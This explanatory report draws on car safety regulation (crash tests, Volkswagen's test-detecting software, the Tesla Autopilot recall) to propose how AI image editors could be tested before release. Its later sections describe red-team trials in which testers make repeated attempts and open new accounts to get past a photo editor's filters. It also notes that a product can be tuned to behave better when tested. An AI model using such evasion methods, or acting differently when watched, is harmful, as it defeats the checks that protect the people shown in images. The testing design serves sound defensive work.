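Europe's 2018 regulation therefore kept approval before sale and added checks on cars already on the market, similar to the American sampling. Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered there in the previous year. VDA, the German car industry's association, reported that Germany planned to inspect 70 vehicles a year, rising to 200 in the long term. The European Commission can also test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules.

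### One crash test and its pass mark

US standard 208 covers how well a car protects its occupants. In one of its tests, a car hits a rigid wall head-on at up to 35 miles per hour (56 km/h), with belted dummies the size of an average man in the front seats. Sensors in the dummies record the forces on them. For the head, engineers calculate:

head injury score = duration × (average deceleration)^2.5

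They measure the duration in seconds and the deceleration in multiples of gravity (g), and use whichever stretch of up to 15 milliseconds gives the highest score. A head that slows at a steady 70 g for 15 milliseconds scores about 615 and passes, while one that slows at 80 g for the same time scores about 859 and fails. The exponent makes the score rise faster than the deceleration, to reflect the disproportionate damage that short, violent blows do.

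| Measurement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Head injury score | 700 |
| Chest deceleration | 60 g, apart from peaks lasting no more than 3 milliseconds in total |
| Chest compression | 63 mm |
| Force along each thigh bone | 10 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a one-ton load |
| Combined neck injury index | 1.0 |

The car has to meet every limit, so a strong chest result can't make up for a bad head injury score. But a car that scores 690 for the head passes just as one that scores 200 does, and the law gives the first car's manufacturer no reason to improve it.

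### How public ratings go beyond the law

Euro NCAP, a program backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, gives cars up to five stars for safety. In its first results, in 1997, it gave the Rover 100 one star for protecting adults. Sales fell sharply, and Rover soon stopped making the car. A Volvo earned four stars within months, though manufacturers had complained that the criteria were too severe for any car to do so.

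A bad rating doesn't make a car illegal. The Fiat Punto received zero stars from Euro NCAP in 2017 but stayed on sale because its approval was still valid. The design was 12 years old, and Euro NCAP had raised its requirements several times since the car's launch. Raising rating requirements can also make later legal requirements easier to introduce. Euro NCAP began rewarding automatic emergency braking in 2014, and the EU required it in new types of car from 2022 and in all new cars from 2024.

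Ratings work because buyers care about their own safety and can compare cars before paying. They put less pressure on a manufacturer whose product mainly endangers other people. They also reward whatever the test measures. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US group funded by insurers, introduced a test in which only the outer edge of the car's front on the driver's side hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened that side, which made drivers safer. In 2016, the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all earned its top rating for the driver's side, and only one did equally well.

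### The Volkswagen that recognized its test

Volkswagen went much further and cheated on emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars used signals such as steering, speed and the length of the drive to detect when the car was being tested. It ran the pollution controls properly during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs.

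Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by accident and published their results in 2014. They drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit and another's were 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly complied. Volkswagen blamed technical problems until the US Environmental Protection Agency threatened to withhold approval of its next models. The company admitted the deception in September 2015 and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

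Even in the United States, cars need emissions approval before sale, so the fraud got past both American and European approval. Repeating the official test would not have exposed it, because the cars passed every time. To expose it, a test had to differ from the official one in ways the software couldn't recognize.

The EU had been working on a road test since 2011, and the scandal made it harder for manufacturers to resist. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass a test drive of 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways, with measuring equipment on board. Weather and traffic vary between drives, so a manufacturer can't tune the car to one fixed sequence. The first version was lenient. It allowed diesel cars to emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. The EU later tightened the allowance.

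It also strengthened the rules for testing cars that customers had already driven and let independent laboratories take part, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare a special car for the test. The road test and the checks on used cars both address the problem that the manufacturer knows in advance which car the authority will examine and how.

### Faults, and harm without a fault

Crash tests show what happens to people when a car hits something. Manufacturers use two voluntary international standards for the electronics that might cause or prevent the crash.

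ISO 26262, first published in 2011, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers imagine each malfunction and grade how badly it could hurt someone (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where that could happen (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard's table works like a sum:

total = severity + exposure + difficulty of control

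A total of 10 requires the strictest level of development, D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 require levels C, B and A, and lower totals need only ordinary quality control.

Suppose a steering fault could jerk the wheel at motorway speed. It gets 3 for severity because it could kill, 4 for exposure because cars are often on motorways, and 3 for controllability because fewer than 90% of drivers could correct it. The total is 10, which is level D. If the engineers limit the motor's force so that at least 99% of drivers can hold the wheel, the controllability grade falls to 1 and the total to 8, which is level B. At level D, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is less than one in 100 million hours, which allows ten times as many as the aviation limit for catastrophic failures. The method also has the same weakness as Boeing's analysis of MCAS, because engineers who overestimate how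 well people will react will develop the whole system to too low a standard.

A system can also cause harm while working as designed. A camera may lose sight of a truck in low sun, or a driver may trust the car too much and stop watching the road. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers both design limits like these and foreseeable misuse, which is use that the manufacturer didn't intend but could reasonably have predicted. It doesn't cover people who deliberately alter the system.

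Engineers using ISO 21448 list the conditions that could make the system behave dangerously and test it in each. Then they look for conditions they haven't thought of, for instance through long drives or simulations that vary traffic and weather at random. If they find a problem, they can improve the sensors, restrict where the system works or monitor the driver more closely. They repeat the process until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. That judgment is much less certain than a failure rate for a part, because nobody can count the dangerous situations that remain undiscovered.

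### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a set speed and distance, but the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA excluded 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, the crash was unrelated to Autopilot, or the evidence was unclear.

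In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. NHTSA had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. That time was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. In a group of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

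These drivers had passed Tesla's own checks on whether they were paying attention. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot could do a lot of the driving but had weak attention checks. Autopilot also switched off automatic steering when drivers made their own steering corrections, which can discourage them from taking part in the driving, and its name suggested that they didn't need to. Competing systems allowed such corrections and generally had more cautious names.

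The investigation can't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because nobody knows how many crashes happened with it engaged. Tesla's cars mostly report crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA could still find a defect without an overall crash rate, because a repeated pattern of avoidable crashes was enough.

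On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with the feature. It did not agree with the agency's analysis, but accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla therefore had to correct its design because drivers predictably misused it, even though the law still held those drivers responsible for how they drove.

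Tesla sent the remedy as an over-the-air software update. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) had it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a visit to a workshop often leave a quarter or more of the cars unrepaired. But a high installation rate doesn't show that the update fixed the defect.

The update made warnings larger, increased checks on the driver in some situations and suspended Autopilot for a week after repeated inattention. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its doubts:

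- Updated cars had already had 20 crashes of the kinds the agency had investigated.
- With the cabin camera covered, its testers couldn't find a difference in when the warnings started before and after the update.
- One change, meant to stop drivers from switching off the steering without noticing, was optional on existing cars, and drivers could reverse it even while driving.

Twenty crashes don't show that the update failed, since even a good remedy would prevent only some crashes. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many miles people had driven with Autopilot before and after the update. The agency doesn't seem to have published a conclusion.

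In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department separately ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Tesla stopped using it in marketing there to avoid a 30-day suspension of its licenses, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, which still requires supervision. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) concerns nine crashes in glare, fog, dust or similar conditions. The agency suspects that the system may fail to detect when its visibility is too poor, or to warn the driver in time. Every camera and computer may have been working, so this is the kind of harm that ISO 21448 addresses.

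Some investigations end without a recall. In April 2026, NHTSA closed one into a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars remotely. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), the incidents were rare and minor, and Tesla had already improved how the cars detected obstacles.

### Why test drives can't prove a car safe

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would need to travel about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no worse.

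The table applies the same calculation to more common events. The last column assumes 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

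Even these distances are optimistic. A driverless car as safe as a human driver would average three deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 5% chance of covering that distance without one. A car twice as safe would have only a 22% chance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing this reliably would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

Developers can collect evidence on ordinary crashes before release, but that doesn't establish the death rate, because a car that avoids many minor collisions might still cause rare, fatal ones. Developers also change the software constantly, so miles driven with an old version are only partial evidence about the new one. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025, but it drove most of them while carrying paying passengers.

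Waiting for certainty also has a drawback. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that cars released while imperfect might improve faster and save more lives overall, but that an early crash could turn the public against the technology.

### How regulators approve automated driving

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, such as robotaxis and driverless shuttles, combine several kinds of evidence because no single kind is enough. Their indicative safety target is one death per 10 million hours of operation. Proving by driving alone that a vehicle meets this target would take 30 million hours without a death.

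An approval authority first audits the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. The audit also checks whether the company has a working process for finding hazards, controlling software changes and learning from incidents. Track tests then put the vehicle in dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or another car cutting in, without endangering the public. Tests on real roads show how it handles ordinary traffic.

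Simulation can cover far more variations than track testing. Suppose engineers want to test how a car responds when another cuts in at 20 speeds, 20 distances and 10 levels of road grip. That makes 4,000 combinations, which a computer can run overnight. The manufacturer has to show that the simulation is credible, for example by repeating some of the runs on a track and comparing the results. If the simulated brakes work better than the real ones, all 4,000 results may make the car look safer than it is.

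After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report serious incidents, so the authority can check whether the safety case still holds. If a vehicle turns out to be dangerous, the authority can restrict or withdraw the approval.

The United States has no equivalent federal approval, although states such as California require permits for driverless cars. NHTSA relies more heavily on reports. Since 2021, it has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. More than half of the crashes in the Autopilot review came from these reports, but NHTSA depends on the companies to submit them. In 2025, it opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Outsiders see even less than NHTSA does. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in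 three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records so heavily redacted that it is unclear what the public can learn from them.

Reports can still show that a remedy hasn't worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations involving school buses. Waymo had completed a software fix a year earlier, and according to CBT News, most of the incidents happened after the fix.

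## What should testing before release look like for an image generator?

In most countries, a developer can release an image generator without outside approval, and no law sets a maximum failure rate. Aircraft, medicines and cars all face stricter rules, though those rules differ a lot.

| | Aircraft | Medicines | Cars | Image generators today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove safety | The manufacturer | The drug company | The manufacturer | The developer, mostly by its own choice |
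| Who checks before release | The FAA or EASA, which leave much of the work to the company | The FDA, which can reanalyze the data | A national authority in the EU; nobody in the United States | The developer and any outsiders it invites |
| What counts as enough | Less than about one catastrophic failure of each kind per billion flight hours | Benefits that outweigh the risks, shown in controlled trials | A pass on every required standard and no known safety defect | No agreed figure |
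| How misuse counts | The analysis covers pilots' mistakes; separate rules cover sabotage | The company studies how people might abuse the drug | Foreseeable misuse can make a design defective | Each developer decides, except under the EU ban on intimate images |
| Who approves changes | The regulator | The regulator, for major changes | The manufacturer in the United States; the authority in the EU | The developer |
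| What happens after release | Compulsory defect reports and repair orders | Side-effect reports, new warnings, withdrawal | Investigations and recalls | Quick fixes online, but no recall of downloaded copies |

### What carries over and what doesn't

The burden of proof carries over most easily from drug regulation, since an image developer is in much the same position as a drug company. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) lists this burden and the FDA's wide access to company information among the core ways in which the agency's oversight reduces risk. Developers can also adopt aviation's rule that worse failures must be rarer, and drug researchers' practice of writing stopping rules before a trial begins.

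An image filter also differs from an aircraft part because people deliberately look for its weaknesses. Those who want a sexual picture of a classmate tell each other what they find, so a measured miss rate may not last. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems roughly as regulators certify aircraft. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies, and statistical tests would then show whether the system stays below it. The method treats failures as random events and makes no claim about deliberate attacks. It could cover a sexual picture that nobody requested, but a photo editor would need a separate test by people trying to defeat its safeguards.

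An online image generator may change every week and need retesting each time, unlike an approved aircraft design, which stays much the same for years. The FDA can partly address this problem for medical devices that use AI by approving the maker's plan for future changes along with the device. The developer of an image generator could likewise agree in advance which changes need only an automatic retest and which need a full one.

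Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a developer that plans to publish them should test the model with every outer filter removed, and again after someone has tried to retrain it.

The person at risk has often never used the product. A patient accepts a drug's side effects for the chance of getting better, but a classmate shown in a generated image gets no benefit from the generator and can't protect herself by switching to another product. She therefore needs a limit that the company can't weaken for convenience, and a way to report an image without opening an account.

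*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives another reason to treat these comparisons with care: people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard. Two reviewers will usually agree on whether a picture shows a nude person, but they may well disagree about satire or a removed headscarf.

### Approval before sale

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, proposed an FDA-style system for AI, according to *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026). Companies would have to satisfy a regulator that a product is safe before releasing it. Hinton said that convincing the FDA about a drug costs around $1 billion and that AI should face at least a requirement of this kind (IT之家, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). He was worried mainly about AI that improves itself, and he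 wasn't proposing that photo editors undergo testing that expensive.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes such a system in detail, modeled on the FAA's process. A developer would need permission before training any model above a high threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet, and the developer would plan an experiment for each. If the results met every requirement, the regulator would set conditions for release and later monitoring.

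History is one reason to test before release. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress required evidence of safety the next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many industries got strict outside checks only after a disaster like this one. Image generators have already had a disaster of their own, the Grok surge.

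*Certified Safe* acknowledges that a threshold based on computing power may not separate dangerous models from safe ones. Such a threshold would work badly for image generators because the models behind popular undressing apps are small next to the largest language models. A regulator would have to choose which products to test by what they can do, such as edit photographs of real people, and by how many people can use them.

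*FDA for AI* (2024), by the American research group AI Now Institute, draws lessons from the FDA without treating it as a plan to copy. One lesson is that a regulator can't weigh harms without clear evidence of benefits, which AI companies rarely have to supply. A developer could easily show the benefit of background removal, but would struggle more to name a legitimate purpose that requires the ability to undress a stranger in a photograph.

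Approval before release makes most sense when a developer publishes a model's weights, because a mistake then can't be undone. For an online service, a regulator could instead require tests to a published standard and keep the power to stop the feature. That would be quicker, and the company could still correct a failure for every user at once.

### The safety case

The EU requires a safety case, an argument backed by evidence, for driverless vehicles, and the same approach would suit image generators. For a photo editor, the main claim might be that the service almost never delivers a sexual edit of a real person. To support it, the company would have to show that its rules cover the right pictures, that its filters enforce those rules, that repeated attempts don't get past the filters, and that every app and website offering the editor has the same protection. It would attach test results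 to each claim and list its assumptions, for example that a suspended user can't easily open another account.

This arrangement exposes gaps in the evidence that a table of scores can hide. X and xAI could have produced good test results for the @Grok account and still had no evidence for the claim about Grok's website. The arrangement also lets a company use different evidence for different harms, which is essential for CSAM because direct tests are mostly illegal.

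But a company can write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. In a 2009 review of the accident, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. The developer of an image generator could make the same mistake about a filter that has drawn few complaints. Someone outside the company should therefore look for evidence against each claim in the safety case, starting with the assumptions.

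*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes that developers make their case before development begins. At that stage, an image developer can't know its miss rates, but it can list the hazards and say what result would stop the release. That is also the best time to decide whether to leave nudity out of the training data.

### Independent testers with protected access

Outside testers need more than an ordinary account. The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets terms for testing the most advanced of these models. When it requires outside evaluation, developers must give testers technical information, enough computing power and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The developer may not store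 or analyze the testers' prompts and results without permission, so it can't secretly train its filters on them.

Testers should have access to the least protected version because a good filter can hide how often the model produces harmful images. If the model produces a nude picture in half of harmful attempts and the filter catches nearly all of them, a small failure in the filter will do a lot of damage. Testers should also try the finished service through accounts they opened without telling the company, since a product can be made to perform better when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars were.

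If the developer chooses and pays these testers, they have the same incentive to be lenient as Europe's car laboratories. A regulator could instead assign the laboratory and charge the developer a fee. Testers also need legal protection, including a promise that the company won't ban or sue them if they break its terms of use while testing in good faith. To test for CSAM, they need an authorization like the one Britain has planned.

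### Staged release

A staged release starts with a small group and grows only if the results are good. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 this way in 2022. It began with a small group in April, started inviting a million people from its waiting list in July, and didn't let users edit uploaded faces until September.

Britain may adopt a similar idea for AI in medicine. *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan* (Mills, 2026) reports that a commission set up by the country's medicines regulator has recommended provisional approval for new AI medical devices, named after the L-plates on learner drivers' cars. Manufacturers would have to prove that a device is safe in real use before getting full approval, and keep monitoring it in case its behavior changes.

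Results from a small group can be misleading, especially if the company invites artists and loyal customers. A private trial also would not have predicted that people on X would copy what they saw others do with Grok. The first group should therefore be a random sample of users, and the developer should treat public sharing as a separate stage.

### What current AI laws require for images

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but neither requires developers to test for non-consensual intimate images. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires large developers to assess "catastrophic risk", the risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without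 meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A photo editor that digitally undresses a million women on request falls outside this definition.

The California law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it probably doesn't cover most dedicated image generators. It could cover a very large language model that also generates images. The developer would then have to publish which kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, but not how often the model breaks those restrictions.

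New York's amended RAISE Act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, but its list of incidents also omits intimate images. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

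The EU code comes closer. Companies that sign it must consider example risks that include CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, but a full analysis is always required for only four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. For any other risk, the company first decides whether it is "systemic", and one condition is that the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Undressing people in photographs doesn't meet that condition, because much smaller models can do it. A company could therefore consider non-consensual intimate images, conclude that they aren't a systemic risk, and never have to follow the code's demanding rules on outside testing for them.

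The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected to a draft that left risks to fundamental rights, including privacy, off the selected list. The final version still leaves them off. The EU's separate ban on generators of intimate images requires adequate safeguards for models of any size, but it doesn't specify how to test whether they are adequate. Regulators could fill this gap by applying the code's testing rules to image editors. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new provisions when it could enforce existing ones more vigorously. A testing standard would also help with enforcement, because it would give regulators a definite requirement to apply.

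### Cost, speed, free expression and small developers

Testing a photo editor should cost far less than the billion dollars a drug can cost, partly because drug trials need patients and years of waiting. If a test picture costs five cents, 25,000 of them cost $1,250, and one person who spends ten seconds on each can check them all in about 69 hours. Skilled testers cost more, but still little for a company with millions of users. The AI Now Institute's *What does the FDA do* notes that a regulator can match the rigor of an evaluation to the intended use. A tool that only draws landscapes needs very little testing.

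Speed is a more serious problem. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told a G20 meeting in September 2026 that an "FDA for AI" would be a disaster because AI companies release new models every two months and these would get stuck in a queue (IANS, *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20*, 2026). A 20-day test by outsiders would take up about half of a two-month cycle. But testers can start before the model is finished, and small updates can go through an automatic test overnight. A rule could also let the company proceed if the regulator misses a deadline, though Congress abandoned that approach for drugs in 1962.

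According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks would rather rely on product liability and existing law, which he says already covers non-consensual imagery. Liability gives companies a reason to test, but it works only after someone has suffered harm, and Europe's new liability rules don't compensate humiliation alone. Sacks was open to audits and disclosure, so even a strong opponent of approval might accept published test results checked by an outsider.

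Strict rules don't always hold an industry back. *Frontier AI Auditing* says aviation leaders supported the first federal safety law in 1926 because they thought aircraft couldn't reach their commercial potential without it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, and notes that flying became much safer as the rules tightened. Better engines and radar also made flying safer.

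In the United States, a developer could argue that requiring a license to release a model is like requiring one to publish a book. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that an approval process would give developers enough procedural protection even if the First Amendment protects language models. For images, regulators can avoid much of the conflict by limiting compulsory tests to harms such as intimate pictures of real people. The objection would be much stronger if officials also graded political satire. A standard should also set a maximum false alarm rate, because limiting only misses would push developers to refuse lawful pictures.

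Sacks also said that the young founders of Google and Meta might never have got through an approval process. California and New York deal with this by placing most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and neither law is aimed at small developers (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). That works badly for intimate images, because a nudifying app made by two people can do great harm. It would be fairer to keep the limits the same for everyone and make the tests cheaper, for instance with shared test sets and filters that a small company can adopt along with their test results. The EU code already lets small companies ask the AI Office for help with outside testing.

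### A release plan for a new photo editor

Suppose a company wants to release an image editor that lets users upload a photograph and describe a change. The editor will run only on the company's own servers. The limits, sample sizes and user numbers below are illustrative, and a real company or regulator would have to justify its own.

The company writes the rules first. It can't check whether the person in a photograph has consented, so it forbids every edit that makes the person more exposed or sexualized, including bikini edits. It then asks people outside the company, including women who wear headscarves, what else could hurt them, and sets limits for each hazard.

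| Hazard | Highest miss rate | Tests | Highest false alarm rate | Harmless requests for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual or revealing edit of an adult | 0.1% | 7,800 | 5% | New winter coats; better light in beach photographs |
| Sexual edit of a child (age check only) | 0.5% | 1,560 | 15% | Photographs of young-looking adults |
| Removal of religious clothing | 1% | 780 | 5% | A new color for a headscarf; removal of a sun hat |
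| Gore added to a real person | 1% | 780 | 5% | Halloween makeup; first-aid training |
| Real person shown committing a crime | 2% | 390 | 5% | Obvious satire; costumes for a play |
| Harmful change that nobody requested | 0.1% | 7,800 | 1% | The same 7,800 everyday edits |

The sample sizes allow for a few failures. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean tests would be enough to support a 0.1% limit. But an editor with a true miss rate of 0.02%, five times better than required, would have only a 55% chance of getting through them without a failure. With 7,800 tests and up to three failures allowed, that chance rises to 93%, while an editor exactly at the limit still passes less than 5% of the time. The other rows use the same calculation:

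number of tests ≈ 7.8 ÷ highest miss rate

In every row except the last, the company measures the false alarm rate with 1,000 harmless requests per hazard. It can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% only if the safeguards refuse no more than 38 of those requests.

Testers use photographs of adult volunteers who have consented to this use, and pictures of invented adults. They vary the pictures and wording widely to keep the tests as independent as possible. For children, they run only the age check, on ordinary family photographs, and never ask for a harmful edit. OpenAI's 2025 classifier missed 3% and would fail this test. The limit is looser than the one for adults because the age check is only one barrier, and the ban on revealing edits applies to everyone. How often both would fail together is unknown, which should be stated in the safety case.

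The next test measures how often a persistent user can get a harmful picture. The company suspends an account after five refused requests of the same kind. In each of 780 trials, a tester gets one photograph, one forbidden goal and up to 20 attempts, and may open new accounts. The editor passes if no more than three trials end with a harmful picture, which supports the claim that a determined user has at most a 1% chance of success. If the editor missed 0.1% of single requests, about 2% of people would succeed in 20 independent attempts, so it would be unlikely to pass unless the suspensions also worked. At half an hour per trial, the test takes 390 hours, or less than two weeks for six testers.

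An independent laboratory then repeats the tests with photographs and requests that the company has never seen, and the editor must meet the same limits. If it fails, the company can fix it and try once more with new material. Unlimited retries would make it too easy to pass by chance, because an editor exactly at a limit would have about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five rounds.

After that, 10,000 randomly chosen users get the editor for two weeks and make about 200,000 edits. Those who agree to take part know that a slower, more capable checker will review every delivered picture overnight, and that people will look at whatever it flags. If one edit in 1,000 is an attempt to sexualize an adult, that makes 200 attempts, of which an editor at the 0.1% limit would miss 0.2 on average. The trial is therefore too small to confirm the miss rate. It mainly tests whether real users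 ask for the same things as the testers did. A second stage, with 400,000 users and 8 million edits, can check the miss rate.

The company publishes the figures that will halt the release before the first user gets access:

| What the company sees | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual pictures of a child | 1 | 1 |
| Sexual or revealing edits of adults that reached users | 2 | 14 |
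| Share of requests that try to sexualize someone | 1% | 1% |
| Share of everyday edits that the safeguards refuse | 2% | 2% |

An editor exactly at the 0.1% limit would reach the first-stage threshold of 2 about 2% of the time and the second-stage threshold of 14 about 3% of the time, so either result would be good evidence that something is wrong. But at that limit, about eight such pictures would reach users in the second stage even if everything worked as planned. Levy and Perl are right that choosing such a limit is a value judgment. A public authority should make it after hearing from the people the pictures would show.

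A change in users' behavior can trigger the 1% limit on sexualizing requests even while the filters are working. A limit like this would probably have halted the release of Grok's photo editing almost immediately.

After the full release, the company repeats the single-request tests for each weekly update, with some new material every time. It returns to the list of hazards whenever it introduces a new image model or a new place to use the editor, such as a button on other people's photographs. Before any of this begins, the company rehearses switching the editor off in every app, website and account that offers it.
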